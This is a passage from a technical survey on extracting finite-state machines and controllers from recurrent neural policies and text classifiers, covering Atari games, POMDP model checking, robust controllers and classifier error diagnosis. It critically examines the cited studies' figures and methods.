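- the ball starts somewhere else;
- the opponent moves differently;
- the game begins a few frames late;
- the console carries out an action one frame after the policy chose it.

Danesh and colleagues did not test any of these predictions. They are close to certain for the pruned machines, because a machine without decision points cannot respond to changes, but only plausible for the original networks, which still receive the screen and may be able to recover.

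The closest evidence comes from other game-playing programs. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) tested the Brute, a program that searches for a good sequence of actions and memorises it. They then introduced sticky actions, which give the game a 25 per cent chance at every step of ignoring the new action and repeating the previous one. A fixed sequence in which the action changes 20 times runs without a delay only about once in 315 attempts. The table gives average scores for the Brute and for DQN, a network that learns from the screen.

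| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute's performance collapsed and DQN's hardly changed. But both trained with sticky actions throughout, so the experiment does not show what would happen to a network trained only on the deterministic game. An earlier experiment by Hausknecht and Stone, which Machado and colleagues reproduce, comes closer to testing this. Agents that had evolved to memorise did significantly worse under several mild forms of randomness. Agents trained with random disturbances scored lower in the deterministic games but handled the disturbances better.

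Random delays stop agents from succeeding by memorising sequences, but agents can still succeed for other bad reasons. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) took agents trained with the same 25 per cent rule and tested them on simplified versions of their games. In Pong, the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its position is a good clue to the ball's height. Attention maps show agents attending to the ball and both paddles, but the agents rely on the opponent's paddle and play worse if the opponent stands still after returning the ball. On 15 simplified games, even the most robust standard deep learning agent lost more than half of its performance in ten, while human players improved in 13 of the 15.

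Blüml and colleagues did not extract any machines, but their Pong result suggests a limit of functional pruning. A decision point that depends on the opponent's paddle would survive pruning if the score depended on it. Pruning would then correctly show that the observation matters, but finding out that it is the wrong thing to rely on requires changing the game.

### More random environments

Danesh and colleagues also tried their method on Atari games with randomness but could not get readable machines. The sequences of states from different games overlapped a little, but most states occurred in only one game. They suggest that the bottleneck or the reductions may be inadequate, so that situations the network treats alike receive different codes. They also suggest that the network may instead have stored many fixed patterns and respond to a new situation by following the closest one.

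Under the second explanation, the policy resembles the parity network before its states merged. Just as that network can be tested on longer sequences, a game policy can be tested by comparing its scores in situations close to its training runs with its scores in situations further away. If the policy relies on stored patterns, its score should fall as the distance grows. Danesh and colleagues don't test this prediction either.

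Randomness alone does not rule out a small machine. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extract controllers from recurrent policies for planning problems with chance events and hidden information, and can then verify them against a model of the environment. They list three weaknesses of quantised bottlenecks:

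- The number of possible codes grows exponentially with the number of units.
- The memory cannot update at random.
- The straight-through estimator biases the training.

The replacement has one output for each memory state and learns the probability of moving to each, so the user sets the maximum number of states directly. Controllers with three states came close to the original policies on all seven problems tested.

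A controller with three states can still be hard to read. The action in these controllers depends on the latest observation as well as the state. One problem has about 21,000 observations, so its full table has about 63,000 rows.

### Machines learned from robot movements

Extracting a machine for robot control again requires handling images, and also continuous movement. In *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies*, Pan, Luo and colleagues (2026) learn a finite-state machine from recordings of a robot arm at work. They cluster the camera images and arm positions into symbols, and train a small recurrent network to summarise each history as a vector. An extended version of L\* then builds the machine.

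L\* looks up recorded histories whose vectors point in nearly the same direction and collects the actions and transitions that followed, because the recordings are fixed and it cannot test sequences of its own choosing. To test a proposed machine, it checks whether the machine has a path for each test recording on which the average actions are close to the recorded ones. If there is no such path, the part of the recording up to the failure becomes a counterexample.

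The result is a Mealy machine, whose output depends on both its state and the latest input. The machine supplies a rough action at each step, and a second network corrects that action using the current image.

Some of the structure in these machines is easy to understand. In a task where the robot stacks Lego bricks, the machine branches at the grasp according to where the brick started. Six starting positions lead to only three branches, because positions that look alike to the camera and need similar movements share a branch. The machine also has a loop at the alignment step. If the brick isn't in place, the robot stays in that state and tries again. One would hope to find such a loop in a policy that reacts to its observations, since a fixed sequence would continue even if the brick weren't in place.

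On three tasks with a real robot, the new controller succeeded in 88 to 94 per cent of attempts, compared with 59 to 76 per cent for π₀.₅, a much larger network that turns images and instructions into movements. These percentages are all multiples of 1/17, which suggests about 17 attempts per task, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

The machine lacks information needed to diagnose the robot's behavior at the grasp, its most interesting point. It shows that the robot can take different branches there, but the second network determines which one, and the machine doesn't show what in the image that network responds to. Differential attention could identify the relevant pixels, and functional pruning could show whether the robot needs all three branches.

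Pan and colleagues report that the structure of the extracted machine is also sensitive to the method's settings. Three different image encoders gave three different machines for the same peg-insertion task. They judge a machine by how well the resulting controller performs, which is reasonable for building a robot but can conflict with fidelity to the original network. For example, they built a machine from the internal representations of FLOWER, an existing robot policy. On a task with five dependent stages, FLOWER completed all five in 15.9 per cent of attempts and the new controller in 28.2 per cent. Since the new controller succeeds so much more often, it does not reproduce FLOWER's failures, and its machine can't be relied on to explain them.

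## Controllers with memory that fail in particular environments

In the deterministic Atari games, a fixed list of actions was enough to keep the full score. No such list works for a robot whose wheels sometimes slip, and a robot that can't see where it is must also rely on its memory of what has happened. If we have a mathematical model of the robot's surroundings, we can combine it with a machine extracted from the robot's policy to calculate how often the machine fails, in which environments, and after which decision.

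### A robot that cannot see where it is

The standard model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has finitely many states and actions, and a probability T(s′ | s, a) that action a leads from state s to state s′. The policy receives only an observation z, which several states may share, rather than the state.

As an example, take a robot that starts in cell A of this grid:

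| | West | Middle | East |
|---|---|---|---|
| North row | pit | goal | wall |
| South row | A (start) | B | pit |

The robot can go east or north. On each move, with probability p, its wheels slip and it stays where it is. Its only sensor reports whether the last move worked. The robot should go east until a move works and then north until it reaches the goal. This takes memory, because the robot can get the reading "stuck" in A, where it should go east, or in B, where it should go north.

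A finite-state controller is a finite-state machine that acts in such an environment. Researchers call its states memory nodes to distinguish them from the environment's states. When the controller is in node n and receives observation z, it takes action a with probability α(a | n, z) and moves to node n′ with probability δ(n′ | n, z).

Suppose someone trains a network on a dry floor, where the wheels rarely slip, and extracts a two-node controller. The controller goes east once, moves from node 1 to node 2, and then always goes north, whatever the sensor reports.

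To analyse it, we pair each state of the environment with each memory node, much as the product construction pairs the states of two automata. The probability of going from the pair (s, n) to the pair (s′, n′) is

δ(n′ | n, z) · Σₐ α(a | n, z) · T(s′ | s, a),

where z is the observation in state s. The controller settles every choice of action, so only chance remains. The result is a Markov chain, a process in which the current state alone determines the probabilities of the next one.

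The robot's chain has three pairs besides the goal and the pits. (This controller ignores the sensor, so we can leave its readings out of the states.) Let x be the probability of ever reaching the goal from a given pair. Then

x(A, 1) = (1 − p) · x(B, 2) + p · x(A, 2)

x(B, 2) = (1 − p) · 1 + p · x(B, 2)

x(A, 2) = (1 − p) · 0 + p · x(A, 2).

If p is below 1, the last two equations give x(B, 2) = 1 and x(A, 2) = 0, so x(A, 1) = 1 − p. Swapping the values of the goal and the pits gives the probability of falling into a pit, which is p. The controller therefore succeeds 99 per cent of the time on a dry floor with p = 0.01, but only 60 per cent of the time on a wet floor with p = 0.4.

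Probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM and Storm solve equations like these for chains with millions of states, and the results cover runs of every length.

The solution also shows where the failure happens. The pair (A, 2) has no chance of success, because the robot is still in A while the controller is in the node meant for B. This happens when the robot slips on its first move and the controller mistakenly switches to node 2 after a "stuck" reading. A controller that stayed in node 1 until the move succeeded would always reach the goal.

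### Retraining at the critical decisions

Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2021) build a training loop around this calculation in *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. They first solve the problem as if the agent could see the true state. They then record runs of that solution as sequences of observations and actions, and train an LSTM to predict the actions. A quantised bottleneck on the LSTM's hidden state turns the network into a finite-state controller, and a model checker tests the controller in the POMDP.

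Their specifications put a bound on the probability of a temporal-logic formula. For example,

P≥0.9(¬X U G)

requires the agent to reach the goal G without first touching an obstacle X, with a probability of at least 0.9. For more complicated formulas, such as visiting two places in turn for ever, they translate the formula into an automaton and add its state to each pair in the chain.

Such a specification allows one run in ten to fail, so a single failed run can't refute it. The counterexample is a set of critical pairs, each consisting of a state and a memory node. The model checker has already computed the probability of success from every pair, and Carr and colleagues collect the pairs where that probability is too low. In the robot's grid, (A, 2) is one of these pairs.

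A critical pair can arise because the network has learned the wrong action or because the extraction has lost information. To decide which is more likely, they measure how random the controller's choices are. If μ(a) is the probability of action a at a critical pair, the entropy is

H(μ) = −Σₐ μ(a) log μ(a).

The base of the logarithm is the number of actions, so H ranges from 0, when the controller always takes the same action, to 1, when all actions are equally likely. If the average H over the critical pairs is above 0.5, the loop gives the network more training data. If it is lower, the loop extracts a controller with more memory and retrains the network only once the memory has reached a set limit.

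This test can point to the wrong cause. The robot's controller always goes north at (A, 2), so the entropy is 0 and the loop would add memory. More memory would help if the network responds correctly to "stuck" and the extraction missed it. But the entropy is also 0 if the network has firmly learned to ignore the sensor, and then more memory would not help. Running the network on the history "east, stuck" would distinguish the two cases, because it would go east if it responds correctly and north if it ignores the sensor.

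For retraining, Carr and colleagues start new runs from the critical states and change the actions taken there. Several states may share the observation z, so they choose action probabilities π(a | z) that make the worst of these states as good as possible. They maximise the smallest value of

Σₐ π(a | z) · Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) · v(s′)

over all states s with that observation, where v(s′) is the success probability computed earlier. For the reading "stuck", with v = 1 in both A and B, the answer is to go east half the time and north half the time. Tossing a coin is a poor way to avoid pits, and Carr and colleagues acknowledge that this step does not solve the overall problem. Its purpose is to produce more training data about the situations in which the controller fails.

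The loop was tested on grids in which the agent perceives only nearby obstacles. In the navigation task, the agent has to reach a goal without touching fixed obstacles or one that moves at random. In the slippery delivery task, it has to keep travelling between two places, with a 10 per cent chance of sliding to either side at each step. The table compares the extracted controllers with PRISM-POMDP, which computes a policy directly from the model.

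| Task | States | Success, PRISM-POMDP | Success, extracted controller | Time for the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 4 × 4 | 1,088 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 160 s |
| Navigation, 5 × 5 | 2,725 | out of memory | 0.95 | 312 s |
| Navigation, 10 × 10 | 49,060 | out of memory | 0.85 | 43 min |
| Navigation, 30 × 30 | 4,045,840 | out of memory | 0.97 | 17 h |
| Slippery delivery, 4 × 4 | 460 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 180 s |
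| Slippery delivery, 20 × 20 | 11,980 | out of memory | 0.99 | 40 min |

The loop handled much larger grids than PRISM-POMDP, although it ran out of time at 40 × 40. For grids of 20 × 20 and above, the training runs came from a 10 × 10 grid, so the networks had to generalize to a larger one. Model checking took a small part of the running time. On the 5 × 5 grid, it took about two of the 312 seconds, while training took two thirds.

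Over successive rounds of retraining, the number of critical states fell and the probability of success rose, with little further gain after about eight rounds. For slippery delivery on the 4 × 4 grid, including the automaton's state in both the training runs and the counterexamples raised success from 0.80 to 0.85.

The loop did worse on RockSample, where a Mars rover must decide which rocks are worth drilling. The rover can check a rock before drilling, but the training data came from a solution that already had information about which rocks were good, so it contained no examples of checking. Carr and colleagues had to force some checks into the training runs, and the controllers still scored only 16.1 on the smallest version, compared with 18.0 for a conventional planner. The critical pairs would show where the rover drills the wrong rock, but the cause is how the training data was made.

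### Finding the environment in which a controller does worst

So far the model has described a single environment. A designer often knows only that the real one belongs to some family, such as floors with different amounts of slip. Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs*, define a hidden-model POMDP as a finite family of POMDPs with the same states, actions and observations but different transition probabilities or rewards. One member of the family is the real environment, and the policy isn't told which. If Jᵢ(π) is the value of policy π in environment i, its robust value is

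J(π) = minᵢ Jᵢ(π),

and the environment that gives the minimum is the worst case for that policy. For the robot's controller and floors with p = 0, 0.1 and 0.4, the worst case is the last one, with a value of 0.6.

Controllers optimised for one environment can fail badly in another. One of the benchmarks by Galesloot and colleagues is an 8 × 8 grid with five obstacles in unknown places, which makes about 12,000 possible environments. A controller optimised for one arrangement of obstacles had an average cost of 36 in that arrangement, but 768 in another and 840 in its worst case. A controller optimised for ten arrangements together had a cost between 94 and 149 in each of them and 220 in its worst case. Optimising for all ten sacrificed some performance in each arrangement but avoided very high costs in the others.

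Solving 12,000 separate Markov chains after every change to a controller would be slow. Most actions have the same effect in many of the environments, so Galesloot and colleagues merge the environments into a single model that stores each shared transition once. For example, moving between two empty cells is the same wherever the obstacles are. In the merged model, an imaginary opponent picks the environment's response to each action from the available variants. An opponent who may switch environments between steps can do at least as much harm as any fixed environment, so solving the merged model gives a lower bound on the controller's performance across a whole group of environments. A search can discard every group whose bound is better than the controller's performance in the worst environment already found, and split the others.

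Hudák and colleagues, whose extraction method appeared in the previous section, use this search in their system, Lexpop. It repeats four steps:

1. Train a recurrent network by reinforcement learning on a small collection of environments from the family.
2. Extract a finite-state controller from the network's recorded behaviour.
3. Find the controller's worst-case environment in the whole family.
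4. Add that environment to the collection and continue training the same network.

The newest environment gets the largest share of the 256 parallel simulations, and each older one gets 0.4 times as many as the one added after it. Once the collection is large, about 60 per cent of the training is in the environment where the controller most recently failed. *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* (2024) describes a similar loop as a game in which one player computes a controller and the other picks the environment that is worst for it.

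The table compares Lexpop with the method of Galesloot and colleagues, which improves a controller directly and uses no network. Each value is the worst case over the whole family, averaged over the middle half of ten runs. The values are probabilities of success for the drone task and rewards for the others, so higher is always better.

| Family | Environments | States | Direct method | Lexpop |
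|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed obstacles, 8 × 8 | 12,000 | 380 | −205 | −218 |
| Avoiding patrols, large | 7,056 | 45,000 | −228 | −171 |
| Drone | 3,200 | 44,000 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| Moving obstacles | 400 | 262,000 | −2,114 | −87 |

Lexpop does slightly worse than the direct method on the small problem and much better on the large ones. But the direct method was so slow on the drone and moving-obstacle families that Hudák and colleagues had to limit it to one memory node, which means no memory. That limit partly explains the huge differences in those families.

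Choosing the worst case matters too. When Hudák and colleagues added random environments from the drone family instead, training became unstable and the extracted controllers had a much lower robust value. The family has 3,200 environments, so a random choice seldom picks a difficult one.

### How close the controller is to the network

The worst-case environment is the worst one for the controller, and the network may handle it well. Lexpop's results on single environments show how far the two can differ in value. Hudák and colleagues estimated the network's value by simulation and computed the controller's from its Markov chain. Saynt, the comparison method, is a planner that works directly from the model.

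| Problem | States | Saynt | Network, simulated | Controller, computed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 130,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Evade | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Drone | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Rocks (reward) | 11,000 | −36.9 | −48.2 | −48.7 |

Each of these three-node controllers achieves a value close to its network's, but a network and a controller that both succeed in 85 per cent of runs could fail in different ones. Each controller also imitates a slightly altered version of its network. During training, the simulator replaced illegal actions with random ones. For extraction, Hudák and colleagues instead removed illegal actions from the network's choices, and they report that this slightly affected performance.

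The gap can be wider when the network must handle a family of environments. In the large patrol-avoidance task, it grew as the network improved. To find the cause, Hudák and colleagues trained the same imitating network with continuous memory instead of ten memory nodes. This version matched the original network, so the imitation was working and the loss came from the limit on memory.

If a controller fails in some environment because it has too few nodes, the network may not fail there. Simulating the network in that environment before retraining would show whether it does. Failures that occur only in the network are harder to catch, because the search never looks for environments that cause them.

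### When the controller can replace the network

Carr and colleagues state that the guarantees for a controller do not carry over directly to the network. The simplest response is to deploy the controller instead of the network. Extraction errors then do not affect the guarantee, because the model checker has checked the policy that will run. This is reasonable if the controller's computed value meets the requirement, as it might for Intercept, and if the loss in performance compared with the network is acceptable.

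The guarantee still depends on the model of the environment. A designer who assumes p = 0.01 for the robot's floor will compute a success rate of 99 per cent, even if the floor is wet and the true rate is 60 per cent. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) lists this mismatch among the field's open problems, since most methods assume that the dynamics are known or closely approximated. Using a family of environments weakens this assumption but doesn't remove it. The real environment must belong to the family, and in a hidden-model POMDP it must also stay the same throughout a run. The guarantee doesn't cover a floor that gets wet halfway through a run unless the model includes that change.

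If the network has to stay in use, for instance because a small controller loses too much performance, we can still use the controller's success probability to bound the network's. If neither chooses actions at random, we can run both on the same history until they first choose different actions, and the runs are identical up to that point. The two success probabilities can therefore differ by at most the probability that the network and controller disagree at some point in a run. We can estimate that probability by simulating the network and checking the controller's choice at each step.

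This bound can be of little use even when fidelity per step is high. If the two agree on 99 per cent of steps and disagreements are independent, a run of 100 steps contains at least one disagreement with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Many disagreements may be harmless, but the bound does not distinguish them from harmful ones.

Researchers can also examine the network directly. In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) estimate what share of the hidden states that the network can have in a given situation would lead to a bad action. They prove that computing this share exactly is #P-hard, which makes an efficient exact method very unlikely. To estimate it, they record hidden states during training and train a classifier on them to recognise which vectors can occur in each situation.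 They then sample vectors at random, keep those that pass the classifier, and run the network from each one.

On navigation tasks with obstacles, the estimated share of bad hidden states, after the classifier had filtered the samples, was about 1.4 per cent on a 4 × 4 grid, 13 per cent on an 8 × 8 grid and 0.8 per cent on a 16 × 16 grid. Without the classifier, the estimates were 24, 21 and 5 per cent, because most of the sampled vectors could never arise in a real run. For the two smaller grids, an exact calculation using the same classifier gave almost the same results as the filtered estimates, but took three to 18 minutes, compared with a fraction of a second for sampling.

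A map of the 8 × 8 grid shows that the bad hidden states are concentrated in particular cells near obstacles, although the policies had performed well in training. This helps in deciding where to test or retrain. But the 13 per cent figure is a share of possible memory vectors, each counted equally. Some of them may hardly ever occur, so the figure isn't the robot's crash rate. The statistical guarantee also depends on how well the classifier recognises hidden states that training rarely produced. The networks in these navigation tests had only 4 to 12 recurrent units, compared with 32 in Lexpop's.

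## Text classifiers and the causes of their mistakes

People have to judge one at a time whether online comments are insulting or questions are insincere, because nobody has written a complete rule for either. A model checker therefore has no specification to test an extracted machine against, unlike in robotics, where a designer can state exactly when a robot has reached its goal or hit an obstacle. The extracted machine can still help explain a mistake that someone has already noticed, by showing at which word the network's classification changed and which training sentences passed through the same states.

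### Building the machine by clustering

L\* ran out of time on email addresses, which use 38 symbols. A text classifier treats every word as a symbol and may know tens of thousands of them. Researchers therefore usually group the network's hidden vectors instead. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *DeepSeer*, present an interactive tool that works like this:

1. Run the trained network on every training sentence and record the hidden vector after each word.
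2. Reduce each vector from 256 numbers to 20 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the vectors vary most.
3. Describe the cloud of vectors as 40 overlapping bell-shaped clusters (a Gaussian mixture). Each cluster becomes a state.
4. Replace the vectors of each sentence with their states, which gives the sentence's trace, and count how often each state follows another.
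5. List the words and phrases that most often lead to each state, and colour the state according to the verdict the network tends to give there.

The network only has to classify a sentence after the last word, but its output layer works on any hidden vector. Applying that layer after every word gives a series of intermediate predictions.

DeepSeer runs the network on each new sentence and looks up the state for each vector. A machine that has to find the next state from the current state and the next word, without running the network, soon runs short of data, as Wei, Zhang and Sun (2022) found in *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages*. They cluster the network's output probabilities rather than its hidden vectors, and estimate transitions by counting. If a word occurs four times in state 1, leading once back to state 1 and three times to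 state 2, the machine makes those moves with probabilities 0.25 and 0.75. If the word never occurs in state 3, they have no counts for estimating where it leads from there.

Most combinations of state and word are blank. One dataset, a collection of news titles, has 20,317 different words but only 205,927 words in total. A machine with 40 states has about 813,000 combinations, and each word in the data can fill only one of them, so at least 74% are blank. The table shows how often the machine agreed with the network under each way of handling the blanks.

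| Treatment of blanks | News titles (7 topics) | Comments (toxic or not) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them empty | 26% | 57% |
| Make every next state equally likely | 60% | 86% |
| Copy similar states, or stay put | 80% | 91% |
| The same, with extra sentences and a fixed chance of staying put at every word | 84% | 94% |

Filling the blanks helps a great deal, but each filled blank is a guess about what the network would do, so running the network itself is a safer way to explain a particular mistake.

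A text classifier receives each word as a vector of numbers, so one of Slimi and colleagues' range-labelled arrows could cover many similar words. So far they have tested such arrows only on artificial languages. In the December 2025 version of their paper, fidelity on these languages was between 63 and 99 per cent and the machines had 7 to 43 states, so the earlier figures of 100 per cent and at most four states don't hold there. Most disagreements were sequences that the network accepts and the machine rejects. They attribute these to too few recorded traces, a shortage that text would probably make worse.

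DeepSeer's states gave the same final prediction as the network on 99.88 per cent of test comments, 97.04 per cent of Quora questions and 85.59 per cent of news articles. The published algorithm returns the clusters but no transition table, so these figures probably measure how well the last state predicts the network's output, not whether the machine's transitions would lead to that state.

The first figure is also less impressive than it looks. About 92 per cent of the training comments were positive, and the network classified 95 per cent of all the training comments correctly, so a one-state machine that always outputs "positive" would agree with the network on between 87 and 97 per cent of them. The news figure is more worrying. The states' predictions differ from the network's on 14.4 per cent of test articles, and the network is wrong on 12.3 per cent, so all of the network's mistakes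 could be on articles where the two differ.

### Finding the word where the prediction turns

Wang and colleagues illustrate the tool with an imagined developer whose neural sentiment classifier has labelled a negative comment as positive. The network's intermediate prediction is negative at the words "ugly head", so it did react to the insult. The prediction becomes positive at the word "quarters", when the trace enters State 22, where predictions are mostly positive.

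The developer then searches the training data for "quarters" and finds it in 27 positive comments and one negative one. She concludes that the network has learned a false link between the word and a positive tone, and plans to collect more comments containing it. She also suspects that the network forgets insults too quickly, and plans to try a design with better memory. The example ends before any retraining.

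The trace shows convincingly where the prediction turned, but the explanation of why it turned is much weaker. Since 92 per cent of the training comments are positive, we would expect about 26 of any 28 to be positive. A word with no connection to tone would appear in at least as many positive comments as "quarters" about one time in three. If the network simply forgets insults, many other neutral words in the same place would also turn the prediction. Replacing "quarters" with such words and rerunning the network would help separate the two explanations. The distinction matters because a misleading association with "quarters" calls for more data, while forgetting calls for a different network.

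A participant in the user study found a similar shift in a misclassified sports article. The network predicted "sports" after "football", then moved to a state associated with world news when it read "UK" and stayed there. This diagnosis is more specific than a list of important words because it includes the order in which the words affected the prediction. An easy way to test it is to delete "UK" and see whether the prediction returns to "sports".

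### The study with 28 programmers

Wang and colleagues compared DeepSeer with LIME, a widely used method that fits a simple linear model to a network's behaviour around one input and uses it to score each word's importance. They recruited 28 graduate students with some experience of machine learning and gave each tool to 14 of them. Each participant worked with one network, which either classified Quora questions as sincere or insincere or sorted news articles by topic. Participants had 30 minutes to explore the network and then 10 minutes to explain five of its mistakes.

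| Average per participant | DeepSeer | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable explanations, out of five | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| Words correctly identified as causing a mistake | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| Words wrongly identified as causing a mistake | 0.9 | 3.5 |

These differences are too large to be due to chance, even with 14 people in each group. But all the participants were students at one university, and five mistakes per network is a small sample of what can go wrong in a text classifier.

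The scoring is a bigger problem than the sample. Two of DeepSeer's designers wrote the answer key after inspecting the network's hidden states and the training data, and compared the participants' answers with it. DeepSeer displays information about the hidden states and LIME doesn't, so the key may have favoured the kind of explanation DeepSeer suggests. The study shows that people using DeepSeer reached the same explanations as its designers, but it doesn't show that those explanations identified the true causes.

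It is also unclear how much the finite-state machine contributed. All 14 DeepSeer users found the intermediate predictions useful, and 11 of them found the state diagram useful. Intermediate predictions don't require clustering, so a tool that showed only those might have done nearly as well. Wang and colleagues suggest testing versions of DeepSeer with some features switched off.

### From a mistake to the training data

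The developer in the example searched for every comment containing "quarters", whatever came before it. Xie, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *RNNRepair*, make this search more precise by using the states. For each state q and word x, they store the set

I(q, x) = all training examples in which the network read x while in state q.

The word "point" should occur in different states in "a sharp point" and "it is not polite to point", so the two sentences would end up in different sets. When the network makes a mistake on a sentence, the set for each word contains the training examples from which the network learned to handle that word in that context. If a set is nearly empty, the network had few such examples to learn from.

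One of their examples is a positive sentence that the network classified as negative:

| Word | Just | noticed | who | gave | that | lulz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples with the same state and word | 43 | 11 | 19 | 5 | 89 | 0 |
| Prediction after the word | positive | positive | positive | positive | positive | negative |

The prediction changes at "lulz", a word the network had never read in that state. To repair such an error, Xie and colleagues take training sentences that have the correct label and reach the same state, insert the unfamiliar word at that point, and retrain. This assumes that inserting it doesn't change the correct label.

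They tried it on positive sentences that networks had misclassified as negative. The sentences came from a set of toxic comments and from SST, a standard collection of sentences labelled by sentiment. As a control, they inserted the same words into randomly chosen positive sentences. The table shows the share of errors that disappeared.

| Sentences added per error | Comments, random | Comments, same state | SST, random | SST, same state |
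|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44% | 50% | 26% | 30% |
| 15 | 63% | 66% | 22% | 52% |
| 25 | 66% | 73% | 48% | 61% |
| 35 | 66% | 82% | 48% | 65% |
| 45 | 61% | 82% | 61% | 65% |

Random insertion, the control, also repairs many errors, so seeing the word more often explains much of the improvement. Insertion at the matching state did better in every row, which is evidence that the states capture something the network uses. The size of the advantage is uncertain, though. Xie and colleagues write that they selected 115 errors from SST, but all ten SST percentages are multiples of 1/23. If the percentages come from 23 cases, the gap in the last row is only one case.

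The repair covers only one kind of error. Xie and colleagues left out negative sentences classified as positive, like the "ugly head" comment, because these often contain no single word that clearly makes them negative.

### Mislabelled data and whole inputs

When no single word is at fault, RNNRepair compares whole traces. It describes each input by its sequence of states, the mix of predictions typical of each state, and the network's own intermediate predictions. It treats the training examples with the most similar descriptions as the most influential. Xie and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits, which their network reads as a sequence of 28 rows of pixels.

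In the first test, they labelled 30 per cent of the 7s in the training data as 1s and trained a network to tell the two digits apart. They then ranked the training images by their influence on the network's errors, to see how quickly someone checking the images in that order would find the false labels. A rival method that follows the steps of training found more of them early in its ranking. But many of those labels had caused no mistake, because the trained network still recognised the image as a 7. RNNRepair and a method based on influence functions were better at finding the false labels that the network had learned. Influence functions estimate how removing a training example would change a prediction. RNNRepair took about a second, after 76 seconds to build its states. The influence functions took 70 seconds, and the other rival took more than an hour and a half.

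In the second test, Xie and colleagues tried to repair mistakes on 23 digits that seven trained networks had all misread. They rotated and shifted training images of the correct digits, and kept the new images whose traces were closer to the misread digit's trace than were those of the training images that had caused the mistake. After retraining with 161 of these images added, the networks read 50.9 per cent of the 23 digits correctly on average, compared with 18.7 per cent after adding 161 random images of the same kind and 5.7 per cent with the original data. These figures cover only the digits used to choose the images, so they don't show whether other mistakes with the same cause disappeared too.

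The paper's introduction lists a third use, finding backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in a network, for instance through its training data, to make it misbehave on demand. Shared states might well expose the poisoned training examples, but the main paper contains no experiment on this.

### Predicting mistakes during use

So far somebody has had to notice the mistake first. Golshanrad and Faghih (2024), in *DeepCover*, use an extracted machine to estimate, for each new input, how likely the network is to be wrong. They cluster hidden vectors with k-means, which assigns each vector to the nearest of k centres, and compute six features from the trace:

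- how many transitions never occurred in training;
- how many states never occurred in training;
- among the training inputs that ended in the same state, the share that received the same prediction;
- the number of those inputs;
- the probability of the whole trace, obtained by multiplying its transition probabilities;
- the average transition probability.

Suppose a recording of a spoken command ends in a state where 95 per cent of the training recordings led to the prediction "up", but the network now predicts "no". The third feature is then at most 5 per cent, which is a warning sign. A decision tree learns from labelled mistakes how to combine the six features into a risk estimate.

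Golshanrad and Faghih tested this on handwritten digits and on recordings of eight spoken commands, not on text. They report the AUC, the probability that the tree assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen mistake than to a randomly chosen correct answer. Random guessing would give 0.5. DeepCover's AUC was between 0.87 and 0.93, compared with 0.79 to 0.87 when the states came from DeepStellar, an earlier method that divides the space of vectors into a regular grid.

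The machine's transitions contribute little to this. The two features that describe only the final state account for 91 per cent of the tree's total feature importance, while the probability of the trace accounts for less than 1 per cent. A list of clusters would work almost as well as a finite-state machine for this purpose.

Golshanrad and Faghih also don't compare their predictions with the simplest alternative, the network's own confidence in its answer. A recent study of large language models suggests that this comparison matters, because hidden states can predict errors well on their own and still add very little to predictions based on the output. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) first predicted errors from everything available on the output side and then added the hidden states, which raised the AUC by only about 0.004 on open-ended questions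 and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones.

### How much depends on the analyst

All these methods need a number of clusters, which the data don't determine. Wang and colleagues chose 40 states as a compromise between agreement with the network and readability. Above 40, agreement hardly changed, so they could not have used it to judge whether 40 or 80 was closer to the truth. Xie and colleagues add clusters until the network's predictions within each state are uniform enough on average, but they have to decide how uniform is enough.

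Golshanrad and Faghih choose the machine with the highest value of

purity¹⁰ × richness.

Purity is the share of final vectors whose prediction matches the most common one in their state, and richness is the average number of final vectors in the states that contain any. The exponent of 10 on purity is meant to penalise low values, and it can determine which machine scores higher. For one digit network, DeepCover's machine had a purity of 94 per cent and a richness of 833, while DeepStellar's had 49 per cent and 4,285. DeepCover's machine scores much higher with an exponent of 10, but with an exponent of 1 it would score about 780 to DeepStellar's 2,100.

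A score that rewards uniform clusters can also be misleading, because a cluster with a single vector is always uniform. *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis* (2026) clusters a language model's internal vectors to study when it gives false answers. It uses the number of clusters that brings the rate of false answers in each cluster closest to 0 or 100 per cent, but the clustering still shows no obvious pattern.

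Kolen's objection that states depend on the observer clearly applies here, but we can measure how serious the problem is. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, trained recurrent networks on 59 regular languages whose smallest automata they knew, and checked whether each cluster of hidden state vectors came from only one true state. They analysed the 1,350 networks with an accuracy of at least 80 per cent. With eight times as many clusters as true states, k-means separated the states perfectly in 58 per cent of cases. It was nearly right on average, but in the worst case the clusters badly mixed the states. Another method, mean shift, was almost always perfect at its finest setting, but it sometimes produced about 1,500 clusters for 2,500 vectors, so it hardly grouped them at all.

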